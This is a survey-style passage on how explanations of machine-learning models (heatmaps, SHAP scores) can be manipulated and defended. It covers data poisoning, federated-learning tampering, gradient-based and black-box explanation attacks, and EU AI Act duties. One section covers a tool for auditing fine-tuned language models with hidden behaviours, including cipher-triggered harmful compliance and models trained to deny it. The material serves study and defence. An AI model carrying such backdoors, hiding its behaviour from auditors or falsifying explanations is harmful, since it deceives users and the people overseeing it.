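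Borrowers have a little influence over a lender's model whenever it is retrained on past loans. They fill in the forms, but the label records whether they repaid, so they can't choose it freely. The NIST taxonomy calls this restriction the label limit. A group of fraudsters could get around it by taking out and repaying many loans of exactly 7,313 pounds, hoping that the retrained model would associate that amount with reliable borrowers. Later they would request the same amount with much weaker applications. Vassilev and colleagues note that such backdoor attacks need control of data both during training and after deployment.

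Attackers have more opportunity when a model is trained on web pages. Some training datasets contain a list of addresses instead of the pages. If a domain on the list has lapsed, an attacker may be able to buy it and replace the content before the developer downloads it. Developers also collect examples and ratings from large numbers of people to improve a model's answers, and some of those people may be dishonest.

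Influencing the training data does not give an attacker fine control over explanations. Noppel and Wressnegger describe the laborious method mentioned earlier, which surrounds each target input with poisoned examples. A supplier who wants to hide a postcode penalty across thousands of decisions would find it much simpler to retrain the model directly, using the methods in the section on weight changes.

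Federated learning gives each participant some ability to alter a shared model's weights. Several hospitals, for example, might train a model together without pooling their patients' records. Each hospital trains on its own data and sends the resulting weight changes to a central server, which combines them. A dishonest hospital can make up its weight changes instead of computing them from data, although the other hospitals' contributions dilute whatever it sends.

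### The disagreement over introspection adapters

Customer fine-tuning services are also hard to classify. The provider keeps the weights and trains a copy of the model on examples that the customer uploads. Vassilev and colleagues group this with openly available weights as model control, which makes sense if only the result matters, because the customer's examples do change the weights. But the customer has to accept whatever weights the provider's training produces, whereas someone who holds the weight file can write any number into it. In 2026 two groups of researchers disagreed about a security tool because one assumed an attacker who could only supply training examples and the other assumed an attacker who could edit the weights directly.

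*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes a fine-tuned language model state in words what it has learned to do. The tool describes the model's general behaviour, whereas an attribution map explains one prediction. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, each to show a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter on all the copies so that each copy would describe its own behaviour when asked with the adapter attached. A further round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. An auditor can attach the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned copy and ask the same kind of question.

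One of their tests imitated an attack through a fine-tuning service. They trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in cipher but behave normally in plain English. The training examples were either harmless or encrypted, so a provider who inspected them might have noticed nothing. In each run, the tool made five guesses about a model's hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The tool succeeded in 57.8% of runs and guessed correctly at least once for seven of the nine models. Its guesses included compliance with harmful requests but not the use of a cipher.

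That result is useful to a provider who would otherwise have no warning. On a separate benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they were trained to deny when questioned, an investigating program using the tool identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method. However, false alarms are a serious weakness. When a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, the tool still tends to report some of them, so a provider who banned every customer it flagged would ban honest ones too.

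Shenoy and colleagues assumed that a provider runs the fine-tuning and that the customer supplies data but never handles the weights. Critics considered a company that receives a finished checkpoint (a saved set of weights) from a stranger and uses the tool to decide whether to trust it. The tool's assurance does not apply in the second case.

The two groups drew the trust boundary in different places. A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that the defender trusts from the parts that an attacker may have tampered with. Shenoy and colleagues trusted the training process and suspected the data, while the critics suspected the weights themselves. The confusion is understandable because the paper recommends its method for auditing fine-tuned language models in general, and people get those from both fine-tuning services and public hubs.

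### Explanation and security duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act can require an organisation to explain a decision even if its service would otherwise return only an answer. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person may demand an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which include systems for scoring individuals' credit. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

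The deployer has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't prescribe an explanation method. A lender could probably comply with a few clear sentences, without publishing gradients or a full list of scores, and so reveal less about its weights. But the lender writes those sentences itself, so an applicant who suspects it of lying needs somebody else to check them.

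The duty to secure the system takes effect later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and keeps the dates of other obligations unless it specifically changes them. The postponed sections include the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. The right to explanation is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But the postponed sections also include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and a company might argue that nobody can invoke the right until those rules apply.

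The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* covers most of the attacks on predictions in this section. It requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. A supplier who builds a credit model on a pre-trained model from a public hub would have to consider whether someone had tampered with the pre-trained model.

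The article fits false explanations less well. It describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake", and an attack that preserves the prediction causes no such mistake. Regulators could still treat the explanation as one of the system's outputs, which the article protects from alteration by "unauthorised third parties". That phrase would cover an applicant who falsifies her form or an intruder who replaces the model file, but it does not obviously cover the lender or the supplier it paid to set the weights.

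## How a small input change alters an explanation

An attacker who can't change the weights has to find an input that gets the same prediction as the original but a different explanation. Such inputs can lie very close to the original, even for a function simple enough to check by hand:

g(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

At the point (1.00, 1.01), x₂ is larger, so the output is 1.01. A small increase in x₂ raises the output by the same amount, while a small increase in x₁ has no effect. The gradient is therefore (0, 1), and the plain gradient method assigns all the relevance to x₂. At (1.01, 1.00), the output is still 1.01, but the gradient is (1, 0). Changing each input by 0.01 has therefore moved all the relevance from x₂ to x₁ without changing the output.

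Both explanations are correct. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) likewise point out that a neural network's gradient accurately measures its sensitivity at each of the two inputs, and that the network itself behaves differently between them. A hospital that recomputed the heatmap of a doctored scan with trustworthy software would get the same misleading heatmap.

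Neural networks have many such corners. Most of the image networks in this research use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The example is itself a tiny ReLU network, because max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). A large network contains many ReLUs, each of which can switch on or off as the input changes, and the network is linear between switches. Sarpong and Commey describe the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant, so a small step from one piece to the next can change the heatmap abruptly while the output barely changes.

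A linear model's gradient equals its weights at every input, so an applicant cannot change a plain gradient explanation of a linear credit model, whatever she enters. She can still change her SHAP scores, which depend on the input values as well as the weights.

### Searching for a chosen heatmap

The corner is easy to see in the example, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so an attacker needs a systematic search. Dombrowski and colleagues use gradient descent on the loss given earlier. Its first term moves the heatmap towards a target, and its second keeps the class scores close to their original values. At each step they calculate how the loss would change with each pixel, then change every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

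This search gets stuck with ReLU. The heatmap is already a gradient, so computing how it changes with the pixels takes a second derivative, and ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. In the example, the gradient is exactly (0, 1) at every point around (1.00, 1.01), so nothing there indicates that it would become (1, 0) on the other side of the line x₁ = x₂.

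Dombrowski and colleagues therefore search on a private copy of the network in which a rounded version of ReLU, called softplus, replaces the original:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

β controls how sharply softplus bends. With a large β, softplus follows ReLU closely but still has a usable second derivative. For most explanation methods, β started at 10 and increased to 100 during the search. The finished image was then tested on the original, unaltered ReLU network.

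The 100-image tests described earlier used VGG-16, a smaller relative of VGG19, and photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Each run used two randomly chosen photographs and altered one until its heatmap matched the target, which was the other's heatmap. The attack worked on all six explanation methods tested, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, and no image changed class. One target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated", which then appeared as the heatmap of an ordinary photograph.

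They obtained comparable results on three other network designs and on much smaller images, so the weakness is not limited to VGG-16. They measured success by the numerical similarity between heatmaps and by their own visual inspection. They did not test whether a doctor would notice anything odd.

### How far the explanation can move

Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a limit on this kind of attack. Consider all the inputs that give one particular output. For max(x₁, x₂) = 1.01 they form two straight lines that meet at a right angle at (1.01, 1.01). In a network with many inputs they form a surface. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so the explanation turns wherever the surface bends. For two nearby inputs p and q on the same surface, the theorem states:

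‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q)

Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the sharpest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, and d is the distance from p to q along the surface. The constant C depends on the network's weights. The theorem applies to softplus networks whose gradient does not shrink to zero nearby.

The two-number example shows how the limit depends on β. Replacing the ReLU with softplus rounds off the right angle, so the gradient at each of the two points becomes a mixture of (0, 1) and (1, 0).

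| β | Gradient at (1.00, 1.01) | Gradient at (1.01, 1.00) | Change in scaled gradient | Limit, λ × d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | (0.27, 0.73) | (0.73, 0.27) | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | (0.00, 1.00) | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.41 | 13.4 |

At β = 10 the bend is so gentle that the explanation hardly changes, and the limit is almost exact. At β = 1,000 the limit is useless because it exceeds 2, the most that two vectors of length 1 can differ. An ordinary ReLU network corresponds to an infinite β, so the theorem doesn't limit how much its explanation can change. The obvious remedy is to compute explanations on a smoothed network, which the section on defences against hostile inputs examines.

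Distance along the surface also matters. The two points in the example are 0.014 apart in a straight line but 0.020 apart along the surface, which turns a corner between them. On a heavily folded surface, the difference between these distances can be much larger, so two almost identical images may be far apart under the theorem's definition of distance.

The evidence that an attack exists comes from the experiments, since an upper limit cannot show this. The proof covers only the gradient method. Dombrowski and colleagues expect something similar to hold for layer-wise relevance propagation, because their attack and smoothing both worked on it, but they did not prove it.

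### Disrupting an explanation without a chosen target

Two years earlier, Ghorbani and colleagues had shown that an attacker can disrupt a heatmap without aiming for a particular replacement. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, and took up to 300 steps per image. One version of the attack lowers the relevance of the pixels that originally mattered most. Another moves the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible. They tested both versions with three explanation methods on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network called SqueezeNet had classified correctly, and the network's classification stayed the same for every image.

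In a control experiment, they randomly added or subtracted 8 from every pixel value. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most relevant pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The number of top pixels an attack displaces is therefore weak evidence of its effect unless it is compared with the number displaced by random noise. The attacks displaced considerably more than noise did. Noise shuffled relevance locally but left the heatmap's overall shape much the same, whereas the centre-of-mass attack moved the highlighted area. Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods, but not robust enough to rely on.

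Ghorbani and colleagues also tried to move relevance into a region they chose. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the heatmap moved to a cloud above the truck, though the network still classified the image correctly. This attack is less demanding than the later one by Dombrowski and colleagues because it specifies only the region, not the exact map.

Explanations based on training examples are vulnerable too. Influence functions estimate which training images most influenced a prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell roses from sunflowers, then altered 200 test images in a single calculated step. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. In one case, the model became more confident in correctly labeling an image as a sunflower, but the explanation listed pink and red roses as influential.

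Part of the reason is the number of pixels. Take a model that computes a weighted sum w·x and passes it through a curved function φ. A small change δ in the input changes every gradient score by the same proportion:

(w·δ) × φ″(w·x) / φ′(w·x)

If the attacker changes each pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the terms of w·δ are positive and add up. If the d weights are equal in size and the weight vector has length 1, the sum is ε√d. With random signs, most of the terms cancel and the sum is typically about ε. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, the calculated change therefore has about 388 times the effect of random noise of the same size. By the same calculation, smaller images should be harder to attack, as Ghorbani and colleagues found.

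In this simple model, all the scores grow or shrink together, so the heatmap keeps its pattern, and the input change that most affects the explanation also most affects the prediction. Deeper networks don't have that restriction. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that most damages the explanation can be at right angles to the one that most damages the prediction, so an attacker can change one without changing the other.

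### Changing the prediction and keeping the explanation

An explanation-preserving attack needs a different loss, because now the prediction has to change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, minimise

L(F(x′), c) + λ‖h(x′) − m‖²

while allowing no pixel to change by more than ε. L is small when the model confidently predicts c, the class the attacker wants. The map m is the one the attacker wants the reader to see, and λ here sets the balance between the two goals. When m is the original heatmap, the attack is explanation-preserving, although Zhang and colleagues call its results "dual" adversarial inputs. They assume that the attacker can read all the parameters of both the classifier and the explanation method. In practice they found it more efficient to run several hundred steps of an ordinary adversarial attack first and only then bring in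 the explanation.

The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong class, and two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. It covered four quite different explanation methods. The first was the plain gradient, and the second was class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. The third searched for the smallest part of the image whose removal would undermine the prediction, and the fourth trained a separate network to predict such regions. The attack produced the chosen wrong class in 96% to 100% of cases, with average confidence of at least 0.98.

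Zhang and colleagues measured how well the heatmaps were preserved using intersection over union, which is the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either. The average was above 0.5 for every method and above 0.9 for the separately trained network. For that network on ResNet-50, an ordinary adversarial attack scored only 0.29. They counted 0.5 as a plausible match, following a convention from object detection. This standard is lenient, because two highlighted regions of equal size reach 0.5 even when a third of each lies outside the other. They repeated the test on a competition-winning classifier of skin lesions, where the scores exceeded 0.62, but they did not ask dermatologists to look at the heatmaps.

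In a dual attack, as the term is used here, the attacker chooses both the wrong class and the explanation that accompanies it. When Zhang and colleagues picked the class and the target heatmap independently at random, their attack on ResNet-50 produced the chosen class at least 99% of the time, with heatmaps that looked similar to their targets. This shows that these heatmaps are only loosely tied to the predictions they are supposed to explain.

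Zhang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to each explanation method capturing only one aspect of the network's behaviour, which lets an attacker produce the desired explanation and still change the prediction. As evidence, they show that attacks often fail to carry over between methods. Inputs tuned against the gradient method disturbed class activation maps by an average of 0.24 per pixel, no better than the 0.22 from an attack that ignored explanations. However, inputs tuned against class activation mapping disturbed the separately trained network's maps by 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary attack, so some of the deception did carry over.

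Vadillo and colleagues present this account alongside the geometric one, and the two are compatible. Curvature explains how quickly a gradient can turn between similar inputs, but it explains less about methods that cover parts of an image and measure how the output changes. The loose link between explanation and prediction applies to both kinds of method. Vadillo and colleagues consider it an open question whether the link is also loose in models that learn to classify and explain at the same time.

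Some methods, such as integrated gradients, tie the explanation more tightly to the prediction. Their scores must add up to the difference in output between a reference input and the real one. Suppose an attacker raises a probability of approval from 0.1 to 0.9. If the original application is the reference, the scores must total 0.8, so the attacker cannot reduce them all to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove this as a general inequality but add that it may not constrain the attacker much. If 0.8 is spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a photograph, each score is about 0.000005, which nobody would see. On a loan form with ten entries, the average score is 0.08, which a clerk might notice.

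### What an attacker can do without the weights

All the attacks so far use the model's weights. An attacker without them can try to estimate the same gradients from the service's outputs, though this takes many queries. In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2023) pursue the same goal as Dombrowski and colleagues but use only the class probabilities and heatmap returned for each query. Their program, AttaXAI, submits many randomly altered versions of the current image and scores each by how well its heatmap matches the target and its probabilities match the original's. It then moves the image towards the versions that scored well and repeats the process.

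The experiment tested 100 pairs of images for each combination of network and explanation method, with a limit of 50,000 queries per image. It covered five methods and two networks for each of two image collections. Every altered image kept its label. The plain gradient was generally the easiest method to manipulate. On the VGG-16 network with ImageNet photographs, the average error between the heatmap and its target fell from 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ after 10,000 queries to 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 50,000. The extra 40,000 queries removed only about a third of the error, while the measured distance from the original photograph more than tripled.

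If a heatmap's scores add up to 1 over 50,000 pixels, most scores are tiny, so even errors this small may be large by comparison. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues give no success rate, and they acknowledge that a smaller error does not always make a forgery more convincing. Their example heatmaps resemble the targets, so the attack works in some cases, but it is unclear how often it would fool a reader.

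The attack also requires the operator to return a full numerical heatmap 50,000 times without becoming suspicious. At a penny a query, one falsified heatmap would cost £500. A paying customer of an image-analysis service could conceivably do this, but a loan applicant could not submit 50,000 forms, and she would learn little from a refusal letter with a sentence of reasons.

Attackers without the weights can also preserve explanations. In *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) developed a counterpart to the attack by Zhang and colleagues that needs only the model's decisions. They report that the attack usually made the model predict the wrong class the attacker had chosen, while the explanation stayed close to the original.

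The attack in *eXIAA* (2025) avoids the long search. The attacker finds the model's second most likely class for the image, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. From a collection of cat pictures, the attacker takes the one that the model classifies most confidently and requests its explanation. The attacker then blends the most relevant pixel values of the cat picture into the dog picture at the same positions. With a blending weight of 0.06, each affected value is 94% from the dog picture and 6% from the cat picture. Only the blending takes a single step, because the attacker must first obtain suitable pictures and query the model on them.

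The attacker here aims to disrupt the explanation, not to produce a particular heatmap. *eXIAA* measures this disruption by adding up the changes in all the scores and dividing by the original total, so two heatmaps of equal total with no overlap would differ by 200%. The table compares some of the results for a version of SHAP with those for random noise. ResNet-18 is a conventional image network. ViT-B16 is a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches and relates each patch to the others.

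| Blending weight and share of features used | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, top 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 0.06, top 20% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 129.3% | 68.7% |
| 0.15, top 80% | 110.6% | 96.4% | 188.8% | 122.0% |

On ResNet-18, the attack changed the explanation barely more than random noise did, and at the weakest setting it changed it less. It also disturbed the prediction more, shifting the model's confidence by an average of 3.2 percentage points at the middle setting, compared with 1.3 for noise. The attack had a clear advantage on the transformer, where the confidence change was about the same size but the explanation changed nearly twice as much as under noise. These results support the claim that explanations are easy to disrupt without access to the weights, but on ResNet-18 an attacker might do nearly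 as well by adding random noise.

### Vision-language models

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends input attacks to CLIP, a family of models that represent images and text as lists of numbers in a shared space. CLIP labels a picture by finding the text whose numbers are closest to the picture's. The explanation is a heatmap highlighting the patches of the picture that best match the text. The attack, X-Shift, adjusts the pixels so that the numbers for some patches move closer to those for a different text. In one example, the model still recognises a bench, but the attack shifts the heatmap towards the ground.

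The paper calls this a grey-box attack that does not need the model's parameters. But its algorithm calculates gradients through the network at every step, so in practice the attacker needs read access to the weights. The paper justifies this by noting that CLIP's weights are public. An attacker without the exact weights could use a related model instead, but this worked poorly in the paper's tests between three versions of CLIP. The overlap between the top patches before and after the attack ranged from 0.59 to 0.86, where 1 means no change, compared with 0.44 to 0.58 when the attack used the right version.

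With the right version, the overlap was between 0.45 and 0.55 on ImageNet and between 0.73 and 0.87 on Flickr30k, another collection of photographs, so most of the top patches on Flickr30k stayed where they were. The paper's evidence that predictions survived is also weaker than its title suggests. Its main results report the largest change in any label's probability, which reached 0.004 on ImageNet. In a separate comparison, ordinary adversarial attacks changed the predicted label with largest probability changes of 0.0014 to 0.0061, so a change of 0.004 doesn't guarantee that the label stayed the same. X-Shift did keep the label in both cases of that comparison, with a largest change of 0.0003.

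X-Shift also reports that removing the part of the loss that targets the explanation lowered the overlap from 0.79 to 0.72. By the paper's own measure, then, the attack changed the explanation more without the part meant to target it. The paper is reasonable evidence that CLIP's heatmaps can shift while the label stays the same, but weak evidence that an attacker can control them precisely.

### Older classifiers and current models

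The strongest results come from image classifiers that were already familiar in 2019, such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50. These results still matter to a hospital that runs such a network, especially if it downloaded the weights from a public source. The input changes work on honestly trained networks, whereas a backdoor trigger works only on a model that somebody has prepared for it.

The success rates of 96% to 100% were measured on two networks and four explanation methods, with an attacker who had full read access, and they don't transfer to other systems. *Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review of how researchers evaluate explanations, notes that some studies report average distances while others count successes against a threshold chosen in advance. Comparing a high percentage in one paper with a small distance in another therefore can't establish which model is safer.

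The percentages may not carry over to other models, but any model whose output surface bends sharply can have very different gradients at neighbouring inputs. The results on ViT-B16 and CLIP suggest that using a transformer does not by itself prevent this. None of these experiments tested a large language model that explains its answer in words. The curvature theorem does not apply to such an explanation, because it is generated text rather than a gradient. A company that shows its customers written reasons would need separate experiments to find out how easily a small change in the input could alter those reasons.

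## Defences when only the inputs are hostile

Every defence in this section assumes that the defender can trust the model's weights. A hospital can reasonably assume this if it trained its own network, kept the weights file secure and runs the explanation software itself. If the weights can't be trusted, the defence may fail. Adversarial training, for example, does not protect a model whose weights the attacker later changes, as the next section explains.

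Recomputing the heatmap of a doctored scan with trusted weights gives the same misleading result. To defend against this, a hospital has to choose an explanation method that gives similar scans similar heatmaps, or train a network whose explanations change less when the scan changes slightly.

### Definitions of robustness

Noppel and Wressnegger found that researchers use the same terms for different kinds of robustness. They therefore split each definition into two parts: which pairs of inputs it covers, and how much the explanations of a pair may differ. One common limit is Lipschitz continuity, which ties the change in the explanation to the change in the input:

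d(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ K × d(x, x′)

The plain gradient of max(x₁, x₂) fails this test for every fixed number K, because an arbitrarily small step across the line x₁ = x₂ changes the gradient from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

A weaker limit only bounds the change:

d(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ ε

This permits sudden jumps of up to ε. A method that meets the first limit for all inputs within distance δ of each other also meets the second, with ε = Kδ, but the reverse does not hold.

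The second limit makes sense only for nearby inputs, because a hospital's scans should not all have nearly the same explanation. Many definitions also require the two inputs to have the same predicted class, since "why is this a cat?" and "why is this a dog?" should have different answers. This condition suits a defender who expects attacks that preserve the prediction, but it gives no protection against an attacker who changes the class.

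### Smoothing the explanation

The curvature theorem in the previous section suggests a simple defence, which Dombrowski and colleagues call β-smoothing. It replaces each ReLU with softplus, using a small β (typically around 1), when computing the explanation. The network still uses its ReLUs to make predictions.

With β = 1, the smoothed gradient of max(x₁, x₂) is about (0.4975, 0.5025) at (1.00, 1.01) and (0.5025, 0.4975) at (1.01, 1.00). The attacker's step between these points shifts half a percentage point of the relevance from one input to the other, whereas without smoothing it shifted all of it. The smoothed gradient still shows which input is larger when the gap is wide. At (1, 5) it is about (0.02, 0.98).

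When Dombrowski and colleagues smoothed the explanations of manipulated images by lowering β, the original heatmaps reappeared for every explanation method they tried. They then had the attacker target the smoothed explanations directly. The resulting heatmaps resembled the attacker's chosen maps less closely than without smoothing, and the changes to the images were about as visible or slightly more so. Smoothing therefore makes the attack harder, though these similarity scores don't measure how often a doctor would still be fooled.

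An older method called SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their gradients. In the two-number example, the average score for x₁ is the share of noisy copies in which x₁ is larger. If the true share is about half, the estimate has a standard error of 16 percentage points with 10 copies and 7 with 50. SmoothGrad typically uses 10 to 50 copies, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. β-smoothing needs only one of each in total and was about as robust in the experiments. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a single-layer network, the two methods agree exactly if SmoothGrad averages over infinitely many copies with a particular bell-shaped noise. For deeper networks, they observed only that the heatmaps look alike.

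One objection to β-smoothing is that it explains the wrong model. At (1.00, 1.01) the real function returns 1.01, but the smoothed one returns 1.70. Depth can make the mismatch worse. ReLU maps 0 to 0 however many times it is applied, but softplus with β = 1 maps 0 to 0.69 after one application and 2.83 after 16. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this drift grows without limit.

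The experiments partly support the objection. For DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network, Dombrowski and colleagues had to start their attack at β = 30 instead of 10, because heatmaps computed with smaller values no longer resembled those of the ReLU network. They also noticed that gradient maps with a small β start to look like maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. SmoothGrad avoids part of the problem because it runs the deployed network itself, but its heatmap describes the network's average behaviour near the scan rather than on the scan itself.

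A heatmap can also be stable because it hardly depends on the image. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 explanation methods on grids of four pictures, where a good heatmap should highlight the picture that shows the class in question. Two gradient methods, applied to the last layer of ResNet-18, were among the most stable, but they produced almost the same grid-like pattern every time and picked out the right picture no better than chance.

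### Training for stable explanations

A hospital can train and deploy a smooth network, so that the explanation and the prediction come from the same model. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) combine three ways to make a network smooth: they train with softplus from the start, use weight decay to penalise large weights, and penalise the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that gives the rate at which each gradient score changes with each input.

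If the size of the Hessian never exceeds H, and a path of length L connects two inputs, then:

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ H × L

Unlike the earlier theorem, this one allows the output to change between the two inputs. For max(x₁, x₂) with β = 1, H is 0.5 and the two points are 0.0141 apart, so the gradient can change by at most 0.0071, and it changes by almost exactly that amount.

Computing the full Hessian takes one backward pass for every input pixel, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimate its size from random directions, using two backward passes per direction. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, combining all three techniques gave the most stable explanations, and their networks reached up to 88% accuracy. However, they measured stability by adding random noise to the images.

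*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* makes β a learned parameter and penalises large values of β. It also shifts softplus so that an input of 0 gives 0, which stops the drift in deep networks.

Adversarial training on explanations is a more direct approach. The obvious version compares the explanations of each training image and its altered copies, which again requires second derivatives. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids them with a method called ATEX. The gradient is the direction in which the output changes fastest, so the output should stay the same after a step at right angles to it. ATEX takes such steps from points near each training image and trains the network to keep its prediction constant. This flattens the surfaces of equal output, so the gradient's direction can change less.

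Tang and colleagues attacked networks trained with ATEX and networks that only had softplus. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the rank correlation between the original and altered explanations after the strongest untargeted attack was 0.69 with ATEX and 0.54 without it. The most important pixels overlapped by 70% instead of 48%. Accuracy was 87.0% for the network trained against this attack and 88.4% for one trained against the weakest. On handwritten digits, the gains were smaller and accuracy stayed near 98.8%. ATEX did worse than softplus alone on one measure in one of the 12 settings.

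Ordinary adversarial training is much more common. It trains the network on altered images with their correct labels, so that its predictions resist attack. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, found that on handwritten digits it did almost nothing to make the explanations more robust. They measured what share of the pixels ranked in the top quarter for importance stayed there after an attack on the explanation. This overlap was 58.5% with adversarial training and 57.3% without it. Two random maps would overlap by 25%. When they trained on attacks against the explanation instead, the overlap exceeded 80%.

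Ordinary adversarial training makes heatmaps look better. If an attacker can change each pixel by ε, the output of a linear model can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute gradient scores. Training against that attacker reduces this sum, and penalizing a sum of absolute values tends to push small scores to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar theoretical explanation for why the maps have fewer highlighted pixels.

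In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured the drawbacks. They also tested an extra layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All the explanations in the table are plain gradients.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
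|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Change in explanation relative to change in output, ImageNette (lower is better) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Faithfulness score, ImageNette (higher is better) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Readers' trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

The faithfulness score measures how quickly accuracy falls when the pixels ranked highest by the explanation are removed. Blurring improved this score without making the explanations less stable, so robustness and faithfulness don't always conflict. But blurring also lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points, which a hospital is unlikely to accept in exchange for a better heatmap.

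The 65 graduate students who gave the trust ratings saw pictures from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and they trusted the cleaner maps considerably more. Bhusal and colleagues found that these maps were also more stable when random noise was added to the image, but Levine and colleagues' result suggests that a deliberate attack could still alter them. If so, readers may be more inclined to believe a cleaner heatmap that is nearly as easy to falsify as a noisier one.

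*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) adds that a stable explanation doesn't guarantee that the model uses the right features. For example, if a network diagnoses patients from the hospital's stamp on the scan, its explanation might highlight the stamp every time.

### Combining several explanation methods

A defender can average the heatmaps of several explanation methods without changing the network. Baniecki and Biecek attribute this defence to Rieger and Hansen. If an attacker moves all the relevance in one map from a tumour to a corner of the scan, and three other maps still highlight the tumour, the average still has three quarters of its relevance on the tumour. Computing four explanations takes longer than computing one.

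Averaging the maps from several explanation methods relies on an attack against one method not carrying over to the others. Noppel and Wressnegger report that attacks generally don't carry over, except between methods of the same family or when the attacker designs for it. Averaging three gradient methods would therefore add little protection. An attacker who knows which methods are averaged can also use the average map in the loss function instead of a single method's map, although the same change to the input then has to deceive several methods at once.

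The hospital could also display the maps side by side and treat disagreement as a warning. That might have exposed some of the attacks by Zhang and colleagues, which changed the maps of methods they weren't tuned for. But Sarpong and Commey point out that explanations often disagree even without an attack, so a strict alarm would produce frequent false alarms.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

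A defence can appear to work when the attack used to test it would have failed anyway. The usual attacks get stuck on ReLU networks, as the previous section explained, so someone who runs one directly on such a network may wrongly credit the defence for the failure. To avoid this, Tang and colleagues used softplus in all their networks.

Levine and colleagues had a similar problem because their defence marks each pixel as either important or not, and a binary output has no useful gradient. They tested a relaxed version with intermediate values and computed the attack on a separately trained softplus network. This is a much fairer test than attacking the original directly, though an attacker with the exact weights might do better.

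These are examples of testing against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Random noise is a poor substitute because, by the calculation in the previous section, a well-aimed change to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, can affect the explanation about 55 times as much as random noise of the same size. The stability results of Dombrowski and colleagues from 2020 and of Bhusal and colleagues both come from tests with random noise, so they probably overstate the protection against a competent attacker.

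Human readers should not be the last line of defence either. Baniecki and Biecek describe a study in which manipulated explanations fooled many of the 140 crowdsourced participants.

### Certified explanations

An adaptive test can only show that the attacks tried so far have failed. A certificate proves that no change to the input within a stated distance can alter the explanation by more than a stated amount.

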